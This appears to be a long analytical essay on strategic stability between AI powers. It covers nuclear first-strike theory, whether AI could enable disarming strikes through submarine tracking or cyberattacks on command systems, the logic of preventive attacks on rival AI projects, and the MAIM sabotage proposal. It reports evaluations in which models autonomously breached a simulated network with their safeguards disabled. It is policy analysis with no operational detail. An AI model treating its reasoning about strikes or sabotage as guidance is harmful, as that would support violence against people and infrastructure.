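# Strategic stability among several advanced AI powers: first strikes, crises and arms races

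## What strategic stability means and what AI adds to it

Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival states have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate out of fear or race for advantage. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced weapons that could arrive almost without warning, and diplomats later brought it into arms negotiations. Writers on artificial intelligence now use it to ask whether several states with very capable AI could coexist without one of them deciding that it should attack or race ahead before the others do.

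A stable relationship in this sense can be thoroughly hostile and can still end in war. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that stability removes wars that nobody set out to fight.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s many people assumed that two nuclear arsenals would cancel each other out. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation (a research institute funded by the US Air Force), had reason to doubt this because he had studied where the bombers would be. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) describes his team's finding that in a crisis the Air Force planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases within Soviet reach and park them close together, near the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers there, so preparing for war would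 have made them a target worth attacking.

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence is not automatic, because it depends on being able to hit back after an attack. He took up a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers were scattered and heavily sheltered, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. The bombers would lack what is now called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack.

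In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) modelled how such weakness could raise the danger of war by making each side fear the other's fear. A companion essay, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), compared the problem to a gunfight in the Old West. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not guarantee that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, that reason would vanish. Schelling concluded that a balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. A state should therefore want its enemy's retaliatory weapons to be safe too, because an enemy who trusts those weapons to survive has no need to rush into an attack.

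Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the idea of strategic stability. Colby and Gerson's volume describes it as developing gradually, with Wohlstetter and another strategist, Bernard Brodie, both writing by 1954 that vulnerable forces make their owners quicker to fire. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, credits Schelling, who had trained as a modeller of national economies and treated deterrence as a system that either absorbs shocks or fails to. On Wilson's account, Wohlstetter and others then applied the word "stability" to basing plans they had drawn up years before. The two histories are more compatible than Wilson allows. The worry about exposed bombers is older, but Schelling asked how a pair of rivals behaves after a shock such as a false alarm. His question is more useful for AI because comparing how much each side has does not answer it.

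By June 1990 the idea was official policy in both capitals. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, the two governments agreed to seek treaties that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, reduce the number of warheads on each missile or bomber and favour weapons able to survive an attack. Putting fewer warheads on each missile makes a first strike less attractive because an attacker can destroy ten warheads in a single silo with one or two of its own, but would need at least ten if they were spread over ten silos.

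### Narrow and broad senses

Strategic stability has no settled definition. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) describes three uses of the term identified by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks with Russia. Most narrowly, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. Most broadly, it means a regional or global order in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

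Diplomats misunderstand each other as a result. American governments mostly use the narrow sense. Russian governments have used a broader one that includes NATO's conventional armies, and many Chinese scholars doubt that the classic concept applies between powers as unequal as China and the United States.

Acton argues for a narrower definition than any of Warner's. He calls a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He thinks a broader definition obscures the difference between problems that need different solutions. A state that fears a surprise attack needs better-protected missiles and good channels for talking to its enemy. A weak state that threatens nuclear use to hold off a stronger neighbour's army needs something else, perhaps a better army of its own.

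Acton's definition has to be slightly broader to cover AI, because the event a government fears may be a rival completing an AI system rather than launching a missile. His reason for keeping the term narrow still applies. Strategic stability concerns the pressure rivals put on each other through fear, haste and competition. It excludes ambition, ideology and territorial disputes, which Acton acknowledges are the main causes of war.

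### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

First-strike stability is the part of strategic stability that depends on forces. It is high when a state would gain little by striking before its rival does. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) measures it by comparing how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. The crowded American bomber bases of the 1950s are the textbook case of low first-strike stability.

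Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack during a confrontation, including pressure from fear, haste and misreading. On 18 October 1969, during a border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack, which never came. He acted on a belief about Soviet intentions that he could not have formed by counting missiles.

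A hypothetical example shows how forces and fear combine. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 units if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does, and nothing if both hold back. Striking first then gives the smaller expected loss only if the government puts the chance of being attacked above 60 per cent. Forces determine that threshold. If the rival hides its missiles well, the expected loss from striking first might rise to 95, and the threshold to 95 per cent. The crisis determines how likely an attack seems, and rumour, exhaustion and bad advice can affect that judgement. Acton therefore calls first-strike stability necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient.

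Arms-race stability is the absence of peacetime incentives to build up or speed up because a rival might do the same. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and worry about the survival of Soviet forces also seems to have driven the large build-up of long-range weapons he approved that year. Acton treats cases like this as the same phenomenon as a panicky launch, but over years instead of minutes.

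Measures that help one kind of stability often help the others. A submarine that nobody can find makes a first strike pointless and gives its owner time to think in a crisis. But some measures help one kind of stability and harm another. By October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command had begun to keep up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, so that a surprise attack would find fewer of them on the ground. This improved first-strike stability, but Wilson recounts that it also meant crews would take off in response to false alarms. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined an American air fleet launched in error meeting an alerted Soviet one over the Arctic, with each taking the other for the start of a war. Sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons involves a similar trade-off, because it makes them harder to destroy but easier to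 launch by accident or without authority.

Arms cuts can also reduce stability. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To avoid punishment, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A balance between two small equal arsenals may therefore be easier to upset by cheating than a balance between two large ones. Kent and colleagues similarly concluded that, for the actual American and Soviet forces of 1988, cutting numbers alone would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more.

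Limits on quantity can also push a race somewhere else. After the 1972 arms treaties, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, both superpowers turned to a costlier competition in quality. The United States put its money into accuracy, stealth and speed, and accuracy is exactly what an attacker needs to destroy missiles in their silos. (How far either government ever followed the theory is a dispute of its own.)

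### Two targets, and two kinds of attack

Writers often conflate two kinds of attack involving AI. The first targets a rival's nuclear forces, and AI could help the attacker find submarines and mobile missiles or disable the systems that command them. An attack meant to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate is called a disarming strike. The second targets the rival's AI programme, meaning its data centres, chip factories, engineers and model files, and the weapon might be a computer virus or an ordinary missile.

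Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and might attack data centres and semiconductor plants to stop it. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the claim that AI could undermine deterrence. If AI cannot threaten well-hidden nuclear forces, a rival loses its most urgent reason to attack the project, though it may still fear economic or conventional military dominance. Even if AI can threaten those forces, it does not follow that bombing data centres would stop the project.

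The two attacks also differ in what they could achieve. A state that destroys its enemy's missiles hopes to escape retaliation, but one that destroys its enemy's data centres must expect retaliation because the missiles remain. Schelling's gunfighter logic, in which shooting first spares the shooter, therefore fits attacks on nuclear forces closely but attacks on AI programmes only loosely. The defences differ too, since adding a missile submarine makes a disarming strike harder but does not protect data centres from sabotage.

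Much of the existing writing on "AI and strategic stability" is about what happens when armed forces put AI into their own early-warning and command systems, and concerns neither target. Horowitz argues that the effect depends mostly on second-strike capability, because the more a state trusts its retaliatory forces, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with automation.

A pre-emptive attack is launched because the striker believes an enemy attack is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining power in the future, when no attack is on the way. American planners of the 1950s treated the two differently. NSC-68, the policy paper that shaped early Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war as "generally unacceptable to Americans", but President Eisenhower's war plans relied on pre-emption, with bombers leaving as soon as there was sufficient warning of a Soviet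 attack.

Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished AI project "preemptive" because it would come before the superintelligence exists. In older usage it is preventive, and the distinction affects which remedies would help. More time to check a radar warning, or a hotline between leaders, can calm a government that fears an imminent attack, but does little for one that fears where its rival will be in two years. That government would want limits on the project or a way to see inside it. If a government believed that its rival was weeks from a decisive system and would use it at once, prevention and pre-emption would be hard to tell apart.

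### The AI powers and the three levers

An AI power is a state that can train and run models at or near the frontier, through its own companies or agencies. At the end of 2026 there are two, the United States and China. The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, as middle AI powers, which hope to lead in some part of the supply chain. Russia is not on his list, but it has nuclear weapons and could still have a great deal to fear from AI that it cannot build itself.

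Companies hold most of the AI capability. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the main sources of innovation and thinks the leading laboratories understand their systems better than the officials who would regulate them. Relations between companies and the government can be poor. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons that ran into early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. China has tied companies and government more closely together through a policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves technologies such as AI quickly to its armed forces.

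Cold War governments at least knew what was in their own arsenals, but a government in a confrontation over AI may not be sure what its own companies have built, and its rival will know even less. The obvious targets of an attack would also be commercial buildings that serve ordinary customers.

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is one of three factors that can shift the balance between AI powers. A state with more of it can train larger models and run more copies of them, but large data centres are fixed sites that a rival can find and attack.

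Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. A successful theft could quickly erase a rival's lead, because the thief would not have to repeat the research or the training.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If this speeds progress enough, a lead of a few months could grow faster than any rival can close it. In that case, Segal expects the middle powers never to catch up.

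## Could AI let one state disarm another's nuclear forces?

An AI lead would frighten a nuclear-armed rival most if it made a disarming strike possible. A government that trusts its submarines and missiles to survive an attack can tolerate a rival's better software. Decades ago, strategists developed ways to calculate the incentive to strike first, and the same calculations show how much help an attacker would need from AI.

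### Pricing a first strike

A year after Kent and colleagues compared the costs of striking first and of waiting, two of them, Glenn Kent and David Thaler, turned the comparison into an index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. For each side, they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of absorbing an enemy first strike, and then multiplied the two ratios:

index = (A's cost if A strikes first ÷ A's cost if B strikes first) × (B's cost if B strikes first ÷ B's cost if A strikes first)

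An index of 1 means that neither side would reduce its losses by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side would reduce them greatly.

Each ratio is also a break-even point, so the hypothetical government in the previous section, with its threshold of 60 per cent, has a ratio of 0.6. Two governments in that position have an index of 0.36. If both hide their missiles well enough to raise their ratios to 0.95, the index rises to about 0.9. Multiplying the ratios loses some information, because an index of 0.36 can also come from ratios of 0.36 and 1. In that case one state has a strong incentive to strike first and its rival has none, which is probably closer to what a lopsided lead in AI would produce.

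*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimates these costs for two identical forces, which allows it to use a single ratio instead of a product. In one case, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missile it targets. The attacker does best by sending about 70 per cent of its warheads against the enemy's missiles and the rest against other targets. Roughly 15 per cent of the enemy's missiles survive, so the enemy can retaliate with about 440 warheads instead of 3,000. Canavan converts warheads into costs using curves that flatten as strikes grow, and counts both the damage a state suffers and, with a separate weight, the damage it fails to inflict. The resulting ratio is about 0.6.

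AI that improved tracking or aim would raise that 60 per cent. When nearly every warhead destroys its target, Canavan's ratio drops to about 0.25. When 40 per cent do, it reaches 1, and it is also close to 1 if each missile carries a single warhead. The exact values are not very reliable, since he admits that a more detailed version would need preferences that are "not known or knowable". But it is fairly clear that the ratio falls as warheads become more likely to destroy their targets, so AI could gradually weaken first-strike stability long before any state could carry out a completely successful strike.

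### The odds of destroying everything

A low index means only that striking first is less bad for a state than being struck first. In Canavan's analysis, the attacker still receives about 440 warheads in retaliation. To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy nearly everything, and the chance of doing that falls quickly as the number of targets grows.

Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding and destroying each submarine and a 0.95 chance for each launcher, all independently. The chance of destroying all four submarines is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and the chance of destroying all 50 launchers is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The chance of destroying all 54 is therefore about 5 per cent. On average, about three would survive, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

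| Targets, and the chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|
| 4 submarines at 0.90, 50 launchers at 0.95 | 5% |
| 4 submarines at 0.90, 100 launchers at 0.95 | 0.4% |
| 10 launchers at 0.95, no submarines | 60% |
| 4 submarines and 50 launchers, all at 0.99 | 58% |
| 4 submarines and 50 launchers, all at 0.998 | 90% |

Small arsenals are therefore more vulnerable. A state with ten launchers and no submarines could lose its deterrent to an attacker whose abilities would be almost useless against Russia. Even against the smaller state, the attacker would face a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives.

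The table assumes that each target's survival is independent of the others'. With the individual odds in its first row, the chance of destroying every target could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent, depending on how the failures are correlated. It would be 90 per cent if one shared cause decided the fate of every target, because the attacker would then destroy them all whenever it destroyed the hardest one. If the failures were spread out so that at least one target always survived, the chance would be zero.

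A shared command system is the obvious common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one fault, or one piece of hostile code, stops the whole force from launching until the attack is over. The attacker's chance of complete success is then 30 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 70, or about 34 per cent. That is almost seven times the original 5 per cent, though the submarines and launchers are unchanged. Adding launchers, which helped so much in the table, does not reduce the 30 per cent.

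### What nobody can rehearse

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, expects AI to give its owner neither a successful disarming strike nor a near-perfect defence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI would have to provide one or the other to end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence.

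Much of Fearon's argument rests on the impossibility of a full test. An attack on a large nuclear force involves thousands of uncertain steps that depend on sensors, missiles and the people who operate them, and no state can test the whole attack beforehand. An air traffic control system is also complex, but it runs every day and its engineers learn from its faults. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI system could give a trustworthy estimate of the odds for something that happens once, so a leader who ordered the attack would have to risk the country's cities on the basis of a simulation.

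People who expect superintelligence tend to answer with a list of new capabilities. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines and that swarms of tiny drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Such a list doesn't address the objection about testing. A better reply is that an attacker can test the parts of a strike separately. For example, a navy that follows a rival's submarine for a month knows that it can find that submarine.

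This reply weakens Fearon's point about the search for targets, but his point still holds for the attack itself. To be 95 per cent sure that it misses fewer than one target in 500, an attacker needs about 1,500 successes in a row. Locating all 54 targets every day for four weeks would produce that many, although repeated sightings of the same launcher on the same roads are hardly independent trials. An attacker could therefore, in principle, meet the standard in the bottom row of the table for peacetime tracking. It could not do so for destroying all 54 targets within minutes, or for tracking them after the rival has gone on alert and scattered its forces in ways it never showed in peacetime.

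Fearon also objects to the terms of the debate, because no defence can suffice if writers may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as predicting a private coin toss. He concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run a nuclear force, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five worst problems.

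### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, in silos for example, or by hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was undermining both methods. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) They estimated that an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the figure rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Better guidance brought those gains without advanced AI. AI matters more for hidden weapons, because finding them means combining faint signals from satellites, aircraft and underwater microphones faster than human analysts can.

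Specialists disagreed early on about how much AI would help one state disarm another. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND reported on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. Some participants thought tracking mobile missiles was too hard for AI. Others feared AI anywhere near nuclear decisions, and a third group worried mainly that an enemy would deceive the AI systems. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI might weaken deterrence by 2040, and that rivals' beliefs about what AI could do might matter as much as its actual capabilities. AI has changed enormously since 2018, so the report is now most useful as a record of the early arguments.

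Geist took a firmer line in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, he argues from theoretical computer science that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike is intractable for any computer. This probably claims too much. Proofs of intractability usually concern solving every possible case exactly, while an attacker needs only a good enough answer to one case. The argument from missing information is stronger. If no sensor picks up a submarine's sound above the noise of the sea, no AI can recover it from the recordings.

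Decoys add to the difficulty, and Fearon expects the defender to use AI to design them. To disarm the defender, even a superintelligence would have to tell decoys from real launchers almost without error. If the attacker's software mistakes one real launcher in a hundred for a decoy, the attacker has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all 50 real launchers, even with weapons that never miss. It could instead fire at everything, but with 200 convincing decoys and two warheads for each target, that would take 500 warheads.

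Random movement protects launchers against fewer threats than Fearon's coin toss suggests. A launcher crew that picks its route by rolling dice can prevent an AI system from predicting where it will go, but a drone overhead can still track it. Random routes do force the attacker to watch constantly, since a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time an intercontinental missile arrives half an hour later. For submarines, Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. However, the attacker would then have a much smaller area to search.

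### Missile defence and the ways around it

A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop what is left after a first strike. If one of Canavan's two states could shoot down 400 warheads, that would hardly matter against an opening attack of 3,000. But if that state struck first, only 40 of the 440 warheads fired in retaliation would get through.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended their method to missile defence and found that a nationwide shield built by either superpower would generally erode first-strike stability. They thought a thin shield might stop an accidental launch or a smaller country's attack without doing so, but the first phase of the American system then under discussion already seemed too large. They also thought that a move towards defence would need effective bombers on both sides, since bombers can still retaliate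 when a shield stops missiles.

The same argument would apply even more strongly if AI made interceptors much better. Fearon thinks that perfect missile defence is even harder than a perfect first strike, because the other side can keep adapting. It can build missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably and surround them with decoys. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into a rival's territory, as traffickers already smuggle drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

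Even if AI also helped to catch the smugglers, a state considering a first strike would need to find every hidden device. If its inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 devices, they would find them all only about one time in eight. Few governments would launch a first strike at those odds.

The weakness in this part of Fearon's argument is that the remedy is itself dangerous. A state can restore its ability to retaliate by hiding a bomb in a foreign city, but the bomb's discovery would look like the start of a war, and the state would have trouble keeping control of it. Fearon admits that such measures create new dangers.

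### Attacks on command systems

Of the ways AI could help one state disarm another, it has advanced most visibly in cyberattack. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had undergone a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. As recently as April, it was news that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

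Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the newer model's record at 12 successes in 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. It also lists the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. The disabled safeguards hardly matter for attacks by states, because a government using its own model would face none. The lack of a security team is a much more serious limit, because an attacker who wants to disarm a rival has to stay hidden inside its systems, perhaps for months, until the strike.

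The test also doesn't show whether a model could get into an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks, because the models started on a network they could reach. They showed skill at getting from a foothold to control, but an air gap exists to prevent the foothold. The security company Irregular found limits on connected targets too. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier above.

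Much of Fearon's answer to cyberattack relies on air gaps. Nuclear systems already use them to a significant degree, and he expects governments to apply them more rigorously as the threat grows. Where forces must communicate by radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. But air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010, reached isolated controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on removable drives. A superintelligent attacker would look for similar openings, such as a supplier's components or a careless technician. No published test shows how much better than human spies it would be at finding them.

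Even a successful intrusion would probably only gain the attacker time. Fearon points out that disabling communications is temporary, so the attacker must follow it with physical strikes or the overthrow of the government. Some forces can also retaliate without orders. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The earlier estimate of 34 per cent was therefore too high. If an outage merely keeps the force still and quiet, raising the chance of destroying each target to 99.5 per cent, the attacker destroys all 54 about three times in four during an outage and about 26 per cent of the time overall. That is still five times the figure without an outage, which makes a shared weakness in command the most worrying of the three routes.

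Cyber weapons can also make the attacker less confident, because a state whose networks may be compromised cannot be sure that its missiles will work or that its tracking data is genuine. Fearon thinks this could make peace slightly more likely if both sides are about equally exposed. He is less sure what would happen if one state could remove intruders from its own systems and blind its rival at the same time. That could at least make its conventional forces much stronger for a while.

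### Who adapts faster

Fearon's countermeasures are all possible in principle, but a state in danger might not have them in time. Building submarines takes many years, while software can improve in weeks, and a government might learn of its weakness only after a rival has found it. Fearon accepts that a defender's speed would depend on politics and organisation, and that delays could matter.

The attacker also faces delays, because a network of sensors able to follow every launcher, or a shield of interceptors, has to be manufactured, and a rival can watch much of that work. Only a cyberattack could become possible almost overnight, and that is also the threat a defender can counter fastest, by disconnecting systems and returning to paper codes. So the state most at risk is one with a small arsenal, a centralised command system and little warning. Even an opponent with far better AI would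 find it hard to disarm a large, dispersed force whose submarines can act alone.

Fearon considers a premeditated disarming strike unlikely in any case, because few political prizes would be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, and about the arms racing states might do to make their forces safe again. His argument also concerns what AI can do, while governments act on what they believe it can do. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, warns that even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, a state could become convinced that its rival was about to gain the ability to carry one out, and start a war by attacking the rival's AI programme to prevent it.

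## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A war over AI would badly harm both sides, so a government that fears its rival's project ought to prefer a deal in which it leaves the project alone and the rival promises not to abuse its future power. A preventive attack like the one in Mueller's scenario is therefore reasonable only if the government cannot rely on that promise.

### Why a promise may be worthless

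Fearon gave the standard explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), long before he wrote about AI. He modelled two states that repeatedly divide something valuable while one of them grows stronger. No court can hold the rising state to its promises, and once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more.

Suppose two states will divide benefits worth 100 in total, 10 of which come before the rising state's new AI is ready. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 from the fighting whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 40 to each, and both would prefer any lasting division that gave each more than 40. Once the AI is ready, the rising state would win nine times out of ten. The declining state's one-in-ten chance would no longer make up for its losses from fighting, so the rising state could take everything from then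 on. Even if the rising state handed over all the early benefits to keep the peace, the declining state would end up with 10, compared with 40 from fighting now, so it attacks.

Fearon's general condition for such an attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war as a multiple of one period's benefits, and δ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. In the example, δ is 0.9 and c is 1, so the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

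The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning climbed from 50 to 90 per cent in eight steps of five points, one per period, the left side would be negative at every step. The rising state could then compensate its rival for each small loss with concessions in the meantime, which a sudden jump leaves no time to do.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie three kinds of war that Fearon had described separately: preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and wars over things that themselves confer power, such as strategic territory. Advanced chips resemble strategic territory because a country that let its rival have more of them to keep the peace would face a stronger rival at the next negotiation. Separately, Powell argued that a state may fight because maintaining its defences indefinitely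 would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A government that saw no end to the spending needed to keep pace in AI might reason the same way.

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, but it does not expect to be invaded. This fits his later argument, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, that AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. A government could trust its missiles to protect its territory and still expect to lose later disputes over trade, technology or its neighbours. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would limit those losses, however, because the weaker state could answer any serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war.

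Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk a world war, though it did not cause the war by itself. He also notes that a rising state can escape this problem by limiting or giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory alongside them.

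### When an attack would seem worthwhile

Fearon's model assumes that both governments know exactly how far power will shift. A real government would be guessing. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, brings its guesses together. Attack if

q × s × V > C

where q is the believed chance that the rival gains dominance, s is the share of that chance an attack removes, V is the loss the government fears, and C is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Let V be 100, s be 0.5 and C be 20. If q is 0.3, the attack prevents an expected loss of 15, which is less than it costs, and the government holds back. If q is 0.5, the attack prevents an expected loss of 25, and the government goes ahead. The break-even point is 0.4, and a single alarming intelligence report could push q past it without any change in the rival's project.

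Between nuclear powers, C could be enormous. If an attack carried a one-in-ten chance of a war that cost 1,000, that risk alone would add 100 to C, and no value of q could justify the attack. This is one reason to accept the conclusion of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. The paper also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The rule suggests why. A state that already has AGI knows it can be built, and may expect its new capabilities to reduce the cost of fighting.

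The rule leaves out the choice to wait. With q at 0.5, attacking now is worth 25 minus 20, or 5. If the government could wait until it knew whether the rival was about to succeed, it would attack only in the half of cases where the danger was real. Each of those attacks would be worth 30, for an average of 15 across all cases. Waiting is therefore better if the government has more than a one-in-three chance of learning the truth while it can still act. A government that expects its rival's breakthrough to be sudden or invisible has a reason to attack early, on weak evidence.

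### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. This influential proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

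The argument is that a monopoly on superintelligence would let its owner develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps even escape nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on assurances that the owner would use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Every major power therefore has reason to watch the others' projects and to stop any that threatens its survival. The argument also assumes that stopping a project is feasible, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with weak security. If all this is true and everyone knows it, a state should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and should not make one.

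Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. They hope the milder responses will make the more severe ones unnecessary.

They do not think the arrangement would stay stable without maintenance. Rivals would have to tell each other what would provoke a response and how severe it would be. Rivals would also need to be able to carry out sabotage, and to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services. New data centres should be built far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians. States should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that the protection looks like a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections and other forms of verification would supplement spying.

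Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt MAIM's premise that either power could win a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion", could turn a small lead into a large one. They add that governments cannot base national security on the hope that the companies planning for intelligence recursion are wrong. Their reply supports taking q seriously, but it doesn't establish that q is high.

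### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, doubted in a March 2025 commentary that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project was credible. Mazarr restates the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), writing that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The three also doubted that even a credible threat would deter, because a state that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged.

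Suppose success would be worth 100 to the racing state and the attempt uses resources worth 10. If sabotage works four times out of five, the attempt still has an expected net value of 10 (20 minus 10), so the state goes ahead. Sabotage has to work more than nine times out of ten to deter the state, unless the state also faces some further punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their ordinary work. Unlike nuclear deterrence, sabotage does not depend on retaliation, and it can discourage a project even when nobody can prove who did it. They concede that a determined rival might press on, but they think MAIM would still be useful because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might turn to less risky methods of development, and would reveal its intentions to others.

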